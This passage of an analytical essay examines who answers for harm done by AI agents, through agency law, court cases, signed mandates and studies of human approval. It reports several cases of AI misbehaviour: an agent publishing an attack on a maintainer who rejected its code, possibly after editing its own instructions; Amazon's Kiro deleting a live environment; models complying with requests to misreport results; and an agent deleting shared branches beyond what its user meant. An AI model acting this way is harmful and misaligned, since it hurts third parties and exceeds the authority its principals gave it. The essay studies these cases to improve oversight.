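The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent's speed and unbroken activity support the first possibility. But the operator could have sent it messages at any time during the 59 hours, and might have invented the personality file afterwards. The estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence against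 his preferred explanation in some detail.

### What the operator has to answer for

The case is simple if the operator ordered the attack. Otherwise, the result they asked for was harmless and arguably useful, and their difficulties start with the means available to the agent and the limits placed on it.

The operator can point out that the attack broke the file's rule against being an asshole. But the file also included an instruction to push back, and it described almost everything else as fair game. Somebody who writes both instructions should be able to explain how the agent was supposed to reconcile them when a maintainer rejected its code. A rejection was easy to foresee, since maintainers turn down proposed changes all the time.

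It is less clear whether the operator wrote all of it. They said they did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others resemble a model's style, and Shambaugh thinks the file is most likely a mixture of human and model writing. If the agent added the most combative lines, the operator still has to explain why they let it revise its own standing instructions without keeping track of the changes. The makers of OpenClaw have a similar question to answer, because the invitation for the agent to edit the file comes from their default version.

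The operator kept the agent running for the next six days, which is harder to excuse, and has not explained why. By then it mattered little who had written which line of the instructions, because the operator knew what the agent had done under them and, as far as the published account shows, responded with one short message about professionalism. In the operator's favour, the agent carried out no further attacks. But Shambaugh was left with an article about him online and nobody he could ask to remove it.

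### Vague objectives and dishonesty

The operator may have given vague instructions simply out of lack of interest. Vagueness can also be convenient, and Köbis and colleagues tested experimentally whether people take advantage of it.

In one experiment, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more if the reported numbers were higher than the actual rolls. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

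| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program, by rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program, by examples | Picked one of three sets of training data, from honest to always reporting six | About 50% |
| A program, by a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

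The results were very similar in a second study of 801 people, where participants who had a program available could choose whether to use it. About half of them used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it.

For the 15% figure, Köbis and colleagues counted people in the goal group as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, so stopping one notch short counted as partial cheating. Their main findings still held when they analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories. Their explanation is that people avoid lying partly because they do not want to see themselves as liars. Turning a dial towards profit is more comfortable than writing a rule to report a six after rolling a one, which is hard not to recognise as a lie.

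People instruct most AI agents in ordinary language, which did not have the same effect as the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for human and machine agents, they classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people.

Human and AI agents responded differently to requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused, although they had a financial incentive to comply. In another task, where hiding income took money from the Red Cross, the models complied with roughly 60% of such requests, still more than people did. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. The findings about how people use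 rules, examples and goals do not depend on these models.

The researchers also tried adding reminders in different places. One reminder, based on values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic profess, was that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. Every model except GPT-4 still usually cheated in the die-roll task after this reminder. The most effective addition, placed at the end of the user's message, was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls. Köbis and colleagues found this discouraging because somebody would have to write a new ban for every task. A deployer who leaves limits unstated and relies on the model's general principles may therefore have weaker protection than one who states them.

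None of this shows what a particular person intended. A sales manager who tells an agent to maximise revenue may not have thought about honesty. But the experiments weaken "I never told it to lie" as a defence, because participants were much more willing to ask for cheating when they could set a goal or pick examples instead of explicitly telling the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. "Respond how you want" has a similar drawback, because it left MJ Rathbun's operator with no decision to defend about what the agent wrote. Nothing published suggests that the operator hoped for an attack.

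### Whose knowledge counts?

Courts sometimes have to decide what a person knew when software acted without them. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), although the case concerned contracts and much simpler programs than AI agents.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges and placed most of the orders on Quoine's, so the supply of orders dwindled. A few days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few market prices, while the going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin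 for about 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about the mistake, or should have known about it and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades until they were over.

A four-to-one majority of the court looked to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so it could only do what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had set it up to do. The majority asked whether he had chosen the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that. He did not need to have foreseen the exact mistake, only the type. The judges accepted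 that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and B2C2 won its contract claim. They also held that there had been no mistake about the terms of the trades, so the outcome did not depend on Boonen's knowledge alone.

The majority extended the inquiry beyond the moment of programming to anything the programmer, or the person running the software, learned before the contract was formed. Otherwise somebody could discover a mistake, leave the software running to profit from it, and plead ignorance.

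This reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that writes its own subgoals. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts deterministic algorithms, in which each step traces back to a programmer's decision, with systems that may give different outputs for the same input. The main difficulty is probably that nobody chose the output, rather than that it varies, because a developer could make a model give the same answer every time without anyone having chosen that answer. Boonen had picked the number 10, but no human picked Shambaugh as a target if the operator's account is true.

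It is also unclear who would count as MJ Rathbun's programmer. Several companies trained the models, the makers of OpenClaw wrote the default personality file, the operator adapted it, and the agent may have edited it. Questioning the people involved would probably reveal no knowledge of an attack on a maintainer. The majority's interest in types of mistake would help a little, because the operator might have realised that an agent told not to stand down could attack a critic. The majority's longer period of inquiry would help more, because by analogy it would cover the six days in which the operator knew about the attack and kept the agent running, though not the attack itself.

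Judging people by what they knew can also reward them for not checking. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements persuade more of them, while nobody checks the messages. An English offence of making false statements to investors requires the company to have known that a statement was false or to have been reckless about it, and both might be hard to prove. The Singapore judges treat shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, which would cover some companies like this, but not one that had no particular reason for suspicion.

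Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would instead have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen himself reacted at 6.15 the next morning by emailing Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and did not accept that people who use them agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because nobody has to find the programmer. Most people shown the rejected code and the article about Shambaugh would have seen at once that something had gone wrong. But Mance was deciding whether B2C2 could keep a windfall, and he could do that without finding that Boonen had done anything wrong when he wrote the program. Using the test to blame MJ Rathbun's operator would mean judging them on an article they say they had not read. The test gives a much better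 reason for taking the article down than for blaming the operator.

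## The delegation: what authority the agent was given

Besides a goal, the operator gave the agent MJ Rathbun a blog, a GitHub account and instructions to answer people without asking first. These were part of the delegation. Courts have long had to decide how far such a grant of authority extends when one person acts for another, and much legal writing about AI agents starts from the rules they developed, known as the law of agency.

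### Authority between people

In law, agency arises when a principal and a human agent both agree that the human agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Actual authority covers what the principal has indicated the human agent may do, whether expressly or by implication.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a human agent whose principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. The principal did not say which to use, but an agent who picks UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable is probably acting within their implied authority. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may have to pay the extra $50 themselves.

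Apparent authority protects outsiders. If a company gives an employee the title of vice-president of operations and matching business cards, a supplier can often hold the company to a large order the employee signs, even if the company had privately told the employee not to sign such orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which uses the alternative name "ostensible authority", states that the impression of authority must come from the principal's own words or conduct, and that the outsider must have reasonably relied on it.

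Sub-delegation happens when a human agent passes the work on to somebody else. This generally requires the principal's consent, and the original agent still answers to the principal for how the work turns out. Ratification is approval after the event. If a firm discovers that an employee bought a van without authority, but keeps and uses the van, a court will probably treat the purchase as authorised from the start. The principal normally has to know the important facts before ratifying.

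### What carries over to software

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes how principals commonly try to avoid liability by arguing either that no agency relationship existed or that the human agent exceeded their authority. When the second defence succeeds, an outsider who dealt with the human agent can still sue that agent, because the law assumes that people who act for others guarantee their own authority to do so. If a court let a principal use the same defence about an AI agent, the outsider might have nobody left to sue.

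The rules of agency therefore fare differently depending on whose conduct they concern.

| Rule | What it turns on | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The principal's instructions and what the human agent could reasonably take them to mean | Usable, if a court asks what a reasonable person would have understood |
| Apparent authority | What the principal led outsiders to believe | Usable |
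| Ratification | What the principal did after learning the facts | Usable |
| Sub-delegation | The principal's consent, and the continuing liability of whoever passed the work on | The consent part is usable, but software cannot be liable |
| Payment for exceeding authority | The human agent's own assets | Fails |
| Loyalty | The human agent's duty to put the principal first | Fails, unless the duty falls on a company |

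Implied authority is still hard to apply. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Anyone who asks for groceries presumably wants a reasonable price, but during a bird-flu outbreak it is not obvious whether a shopper should pay more or go without eggs, so a human assistant would probably phone and ask.

Ratification is easier to assess because it depends on what people do. The gym user told his agent to undo the cancellation, which is nearly the opposite of ratifying it. MJ Rathbun's operator learned of the attack on Shambaugh and left it online. A court might see that as approval, although the operator's message telling the agent to be more professional suggests some disapproval.

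Breaches of loyalty are less obvious. If a user asks an AI agent for an item under $500, the agent might find it for $425 and $450 but buy it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, even though the user got the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. The company benefits from the deal, not the software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies self-interest as the main source of trouble with human agents, but reports only limited, though growing, evidence of it in AI agents. With AI agents, the conflict of interest lies mostly with the company that writes the agent's standing instructions, which generally override the user's.

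Riedl and Desai would train AI agents to be loyal to their users within the law, and to disclose whom they represent. Training may help, but a company that profits from disloyalty has little reason to do it well, so imposing the duty of loyalty on the company would make more sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends using agency law as a list of harms to avoid rather than applying it directly, because AI agents are software. That seems right for loyalty and personal liability, but not for apparent authority and ratification, which concern the principal's behaviour and could apply to a company with an AI agent almost unchanged.

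### Permission and authority

An AI agent's authority covers only what its principal meant to allow and had the right to allow. The agent's permissions can exceed that authority, just as a cleaner's key may open every office in a building without entitling the cleaner to read the files.

The principal's own rights limit the authority an agent can be given. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) define a user's right to let an AI agent operate an online account. The user can revoke the delegation, the account stays in the user's name, and the agent can do only what the account's contractual and technical terms already allow the user to do. The gym agent's cancellation was within the technical terms but presumably not the contractual ones.

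The owner of the account system also has a claim to decide whether an agent may use it. A platform may want to keep agents out to protect security and other people's privacy, or just because agents do not look at advertisements. Zhang and Xu compare giving the final say to the platform, the user, or a certification scheme, and they favour certification in many settings. Under such a scheme, a platform could not refuse a certified agent just for being automated, but could still block one that was unsafe or that nobody could audit. So an agent working on someone else's system may need authority from both its principal and the system's owner, although in the best-known dispute about an agent's permissions, the same company granted both.

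### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro had concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which the service ran.

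The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* also relays the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operators and gave them the same permissions. According to the newspaper, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. The newspaper also reported another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool, and a senior AWS employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

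Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon also told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action. Amazon said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

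Both accounts of the December incident can be true. Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment, and an overly broad role could have allowed it to. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and nobody would have noticed that the role was too broad if Kiro had chosen a less destructive action.

The accounts assign blame differently. Emphasising Kiro's choice directs attention to the people who built it and those who let it work unattended, while emphasising the role directs attention to whoever set it up or used it. "User error" suggests that the engineer using Kiro was at fault, but somebody else may have made the role too broad, and Amazon has not said who did. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that management had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. An engineer who uses a tool under that sort of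 pressure should not be held solely responsible for the outcome.

Amazon is answerable to its customers whichever explanation is right, because it built Kiro, used it and owned the system that Kiro damaged. The choice of explanation matters more for the engineer and for Amazon's sales of Kiro, which other companies pay for by subscription.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The permissions did allow that, since an engineer with the same role could have typed a command to delete the environment. But the engineer would probably have known that customers were using it, and hesitated. Companies often give experienced staff more access than they need and rely on them not to use all of it. An AI agent that inherits the role gets all of that access, but may not have the knowledge that made it safe enough to give to staff.

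Whether Kiro had authority, as opposed to permission, is harder to determine. If such changes normally needed two people, a single engineer had no authority to delete the environment and could not have passed any on to Kiro, unless Amazon had deliberately waived the requirement. If Kiro asked first and the engineer agreed, the engineer expressly approved the deletion. If someone had switched off the default of asking first, the engineer had left Kiro to decide what the job required, and the question would be whether anyone could reasonably have thought the job included deleting a live service. Amazon's public statements do not settle this.

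Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on. The Decoder thought this was hard to reconcile with an explanation of simple user error, though a company might well require peer review after any failure of access controls. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

A similar dispute arose in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's retail business. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody removed the reference to AI before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that Amazon's systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. This last explanation is fairer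 than "user error" alone because it also acknowledges the role of the company that designed the systems.

### When agents delegate to agents

A person gave Kiro its instructions, but an AI agent can also get instructions from another agent. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce the company's cloud-storage bill. The agent asks a second one to find files that nobody needs. The second lists every file that nobody has opened for a year and asks a third to delete them, and the third deletes the company's tax records. Each request looks routine, and the manager never mentioned deleting anything.

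*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explains this kind of failure with an idea from the study of human organisations. People who accept someone's authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without much thought. For current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions determine this zone, and a model generally complies with any request that does not clearly break a rule. In a long chain, small misunderstandings can then pass from agent to agent unquestioned.

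Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context, and to challenge it or ask a human. This is a good idea, but it is difficult to do in the storage example because no single agent has all the context. The third agent has a list of files but doesn't know what they are for, and the first knows about the bill but hasn't seen the list. If agents query everything, people may receive too many requests, and they then tend to approve them without looking.

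They also recommend that an agent pass on only the permissions the next task requires. The third agent could then have deleted files in certain folders and done nothing else. This limits the possible damage but would not have saved the tax records if they were in one of those folders.

For liability, Tomašev and colleagues follow the contracts. If agent A hires agent B, B hires agent C, and C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims from B, and B claims from C. B cannot escape by blaming its subcontractor, which is much the same as the rule for human agents who pass work on. But the person at the top can hardly inspect an agent five links down, so they propose "liability firebreaks". These are points, fixed in advance by contract, at which an agent must do one of two things:

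- assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user;
- stop, and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

Firebreaks would be stricter for steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company.

### Can software assume liability?

A program can stop and ask before acting, and Kiro's default setting is a simple version of this, but it is hard to decide when the program should stop. The gym agent described its cancellation as a test, so a safeguard that relied on the agent's own assessment of risk might never have taken effect. It would be safer for a separate program to intercept any command that deletes or cancels something, however the agent describes it.

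Assuming liability means becoming someone whom a court can order to pay, which means little in practice without assets to pay with. If agent B sends agent A a message accepting liability for everything downstream, the message cannot bind B, because B is not a legal person. It might bind the company that deployed B, under the rules on apparent authority, if that company had led others to believe that B could make such promises. A careless deployer could therefore become liable for harm caused by subcontractors it had never heard of.

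So the proposal works only if someone or something else, most obviously the deployer, stands in for the software. A company that must answer for everything its agent's subcontractors do will want to know who they are, and may refuse to let the chain grow longer, which would be useful in itself.

Another option is to set money aside. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent could place a deposit with a neutral holder before it starts work, and lose it if a panel finds against the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes tying collateral to an agent's actions. Some person or company has to provide the deposit, and it covers losses only up to its own value. In an illustrative bid from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent offers to do a job for five dollars' worth of digital currency and puts up a bond of 50 cents. That bond would cover little of the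 cost of replacing a company's tax records. A deposit between two contracting parties also might not help an outsider, such as the stranger on the gym's waiting list.

Lawmakers could also create a legal entity for agents to act through. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes AI agents that act for an "A-corp" and commit it to obligations. This would give injured people an entity to sue, but an A-corp with no assets or insurance could not pay them, so requiring a minimum level of either would matter more than the legal form.

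### Making a delegation checkable

Disputes over a human agent's authority often depend on facts that outsiders cannot see, such as a board decision or a private conversation. *How to Count AIs* proposes listing AI agents' authority in a public registry. An entry might let an agent trade only one class of asset, operate in only one market and commit its company to no more than $10,000, with its authority ending on a set date. A seller could check the entry before dealing with the agent, and a transaction outside the limits would fail, as a card payment does above the cardholder's limit.

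Such schemes depend on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the code and that the document has not changed since. A signed delegation needs to cover at least five things. If AWS had issued one to Kiro, it might have looked like this invented example:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
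| Principal | The team responsible for Cost Explorer |
| Agent | One running copy of Kiro, identified by its own key |
| Powers | Read the logs and change settings |
| Limits | One region only, and no deletions |
| Expiry | Two hours after signing |

Tomašev and colleagues outline a version for chains of agents. A token might grant read-only access to one project folder. Each agent that passes it on can add restrictions for the next, so authority narrows as it moves down the chain.

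The credential in the table would have blocked the deletion if the system had checked it before acting. But AWS already had a machine-checkable grant of authority, the role, and it was too broad. A signed credential could be too broad in the same way. The signature would then help mainly in any later dispute, because a principal who has signed a broad grant cannot easily claim to have expected a narrower one.

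A credential also enforces only the limits someone thought to include. The gym agent could easily have been limited to its user's own reservations, but that limit would have been useless because the booking system never checked whose reservation it was cancelling. Nobody could write a comparable list of limits for MJ Rathbun, because its operator would have had to foresee that it would publish a blog post.

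### Buying concert tickets with a signed mandate

Payments are a more promising use, because an amount of money is easy to check. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. According to PPC Land, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had donated the protocol to it.

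AP2 records the user's authority in signed documents called mandates. Originally, an Intent Mandate set the conditions for a purchase made in the user's absence, and a Cart Mandate recorded approval of a particular basket of goods. Version 0.2 replaced these with a Checkout Mandate, which covers what to buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how to pay. Each can start as "open", which means it contains conditions, and becomes "closed" when it refers to one specific purchase.

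AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. If the agent found a pair for $900, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The shopping agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants.
2. The user confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check, on a screen that the other parties trust to obtain informed consent. The user's signature creates the open mandates, which do the job of the old Intent Mandate.
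3. The tickets go on sale while the user is away. The agent selects two for $900, and the merchant signs the order to show that it will supply them.
4. The agent closes the mandates. The Checkout Mandate now refers to these two tickets, and the Payment Mandate to $900 for this order.
5. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate. The Payment Mandate goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, the service that holds the user's card details. The provider checks that the agent may use the card, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
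6. The card issuer approves or declines the payment, or asks the user to confirm it. If the payment succeeds, the merchant can send the tickets.

A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can also require the user to come back and confirm. A sensible merchant might do that here, since "close to the main stage" does not identify particular seats.

The signatures prove that someone in control of the user's key approved the conditions, that nobody altered them afterwards, and that the merchant agreed to supply these tickets at this price. The user could not plausibly deny asking for tickets, and the merchant could not claim to have quoted $1,200. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, calls the mandates "a durable record of consent". An investigator would need other evidence as well.

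The signatures do not prove that the user read the screen carefully before touching the sensor, or that the agent bought the best tickets. If the same seats were available elsewhere for $800, every signature would still be valid, even if the agent ignored the cheaper pair because its supplier had a deal with the merchant. A mandate also does not establish who the agent is. The payments firm Eco explains that the user's signature can authorise a key for the agent to use, but that other systems, such as one run by Visa, must identify the agent. Tomašev and colleagues add that AP2 cannot verify how well an agent did its task and has no built-in way to hold back or recover the money.

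AP2 also leaves open who bears a loss. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks work out their own liability rules. Suppose the two seats turn out to be in row 40, behind a pillar. The user can prove they asked for seats near the stage, and the merchant can prove it sold the seats the agent selected. Neither has done anything wrong, so the user's complaint is against the company that supplied the shopping agent. What that company owes will depend on its contract with the user and on the law.

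## The sign-off: what a human approval can carry

The signature on a concert-ticket mandate proves that someone approved the purchase, but it doesn't prove that they read the screen. Most human approvals of an AI agent's work have the same weakness. After an accident, a sign-off is often the easiest evidence to find because it has a name and a time on it. How much responsibility a sign-off can support depends on what the person approved and what they could have known about it.

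In the gym case, the sign-off on the email worked. The user could read the whole message before he approved it, so it is fair to hold him responsible for every word, but few approvals are this simple.

### Approving a deployment, a plan or an action

A person can approve the use of an agent in general, a plan the agent proposes, or a single action before the agent takes it.

| Approval of | Example | What the approver could know | What the approver often could not know |
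|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment | A manager lets a team use a coding agent | Test results, past incidents, the agent's permissions, who will supervise it | Which tasks people will give it and which steps it will choose |
| A plan | A developer accepts a proposal for tidying up a project | The intended steps and the reasons for them | What the agent will come across, and whether it will keep to the plan |
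| An action | A developer allows one command | The text of the command | What the command will do, and how it fits with earlier steps |

In the Kiro outage, whoever gave the agent the same permissions as its operators could have foreseen that it might delete something important, though not what or when. That person can reasonably answer for how broad the permissions were, but not for the agent's choice to delete that particular environment.

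*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that a person see the agent's plan before it does anything consequential, and separately confirm any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. Approving a plan alone may not be enough, as an example in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anyone approving a plan that included "clean up old branches" would probably have thought it harmless.

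Approving each action separately doesn't solve this problem if the approver doesn't understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt showed a command and not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The last person to approve an action before the harm may therefore know less about it than the manager who approved the deployment months earlier.

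An approval also covers only what the person was asked about. Anthropic found that when its automated check on Claude Code's actions let a dangerous action through, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said earlier as consent. For instance, an instruction to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A manager reading the log after an incident could easily mistake such an instruction for consent to the harmful step.

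### Sixty decisions an hour

Even a well-worded request is of little use to someone who has no time to read it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that this is becoming normal in companies where AI agents write software and employees approve it. They define a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision occurred but no one had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to make the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong, which requires attention, expertise and access to the code itself. The definition applies to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as releasing software or making a payment.

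Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a proposed change to a company's software, and so can review six an hour. If the company's agents produce sixty changes an hour that need approval, the reviewer has one minute for each. They can glance at all sixty, or read six properly and approve the other 54 without reading them. Either way, the company's records will show sixty approvals under one name.

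Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". If one of the changes causes an outage, the reviewer points out that the change passed the automated tests. Those tests may have relied on the agent's own report that it had finished the job. An investigator can trace every step without finding anyone who both authorised the change and understood it.

In the paper, Romanchuk and Bondar argue from assumptions and measure nothing. They write that they need to establish only that review breaks down at some point, not where that point is. Arithmetic supports them to some extent, since a reviewer who gets more work than they can understand must either delay some of it or approve some of it without understanding. But this argument doesn't establish how many companies are in this position, or whether review collapses suddenly, as Romanchuk and Bondar maintain, or gradually gets worse.

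There is some evidence that the problem is common among programmers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. The researchers did not seek a representative sample and relied on developers' descriptions of their own habits.

A more serious weakness is that the definition covers responsibility only for individual decisions. Somebody decided to run enough agents to produce sixty changes an hour and to give them one reviewer. That person had authority over the arrangement and could have calculated that each change would get one minute of review. They can answer for the forty-first change getting so little attention, even if perhaps nobody can answer for having understood it. Nine more reviewers would have restored the ten minutes. Romanchuk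 and Bondar are right that agents' output can grow much faster than a company's staff, but the company can limit that output.

### Who catches a dangerous command?

Anthropic has tested how well people review individual actions. Claude Code used to ask for permission before running many commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would review actions instead in new sessions on most of its plans. It justified the change with a study of 1,053 paid professional testers.

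The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated check on the same commands.

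| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Both missed 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same.

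The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish this result, since people can leave an agent running longer when it does not stop to ask. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the check was better than constant approval requests but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that it had largely protected the agent from malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

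People did much better in an experiment by other researchers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions as they came up refused about 60% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, allowing 96 of 238. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of harmful action, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

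In Anthropic's records of ordinary use, users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so a careful user would have approved most of them too. And people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger in it. The difference still suggests that people engage more with plans, which come up less often and are easier to compare with what they wanted.

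Among developers in the survey who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way, even after accounting for how much they used agents. Warning people about the risks may therefore achieve little. One reason people approve actions without close review is lack of time. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

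*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users would look careless in a log of approvals, although they may be watching more closely than someone who clicks "yes" on fifty requests.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The poor reviewing it reported came from a study that tested only how people answer dozens of prompts in the middle of other work, which is a different task from reading one important change carefully.

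### Do more automated checks make things worse?

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that adding automated checks deepens the responsibility vacuum. Software companies routinely run tests on each proposed change, and a reviewer with one minute can look over a row of green ticks much faster than they can read the code. More tests give reviewers more ticks to look at but no more time, so they will spend even less of that minute on the code and may eventually lose the habit of reading it.

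This is plausible, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct. The experiment on permission policies offers indirect support. Participants who wrote their own rules for what the agent could do approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still appeared in prompts, while those without such rules approved 40%. Having rules may have made the first group less vigilant. But this comparison was exploratory, and the two groups may have been prompted about different actions.

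The claim also depends on what a check does. If a test rejects thirty of the sixty changes before they reach the reviewer, the reviewer has two minutes for each of the others instead of one, which is better but still not enough. A test that only adds a tick to changes the reviewer would have seen anyway gives the reviewer no extra time, and might have the effect that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

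Their argument is about responsibility rather than safety, and a company could reasonably accept less responsibility in exchange for more safety. In Anthropic's study, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded the harm, but it also favors the automated check.

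A company that relies on an effective check should stop treating an employee's click as the main safeguard. It would be perverse to remove the check to make a tired employee more fully responsible for the damage. Someone must still answer for the commands that the check lets through, and the person who chose to rely on it is a better candidate than whoever happened to be at the keyboard.

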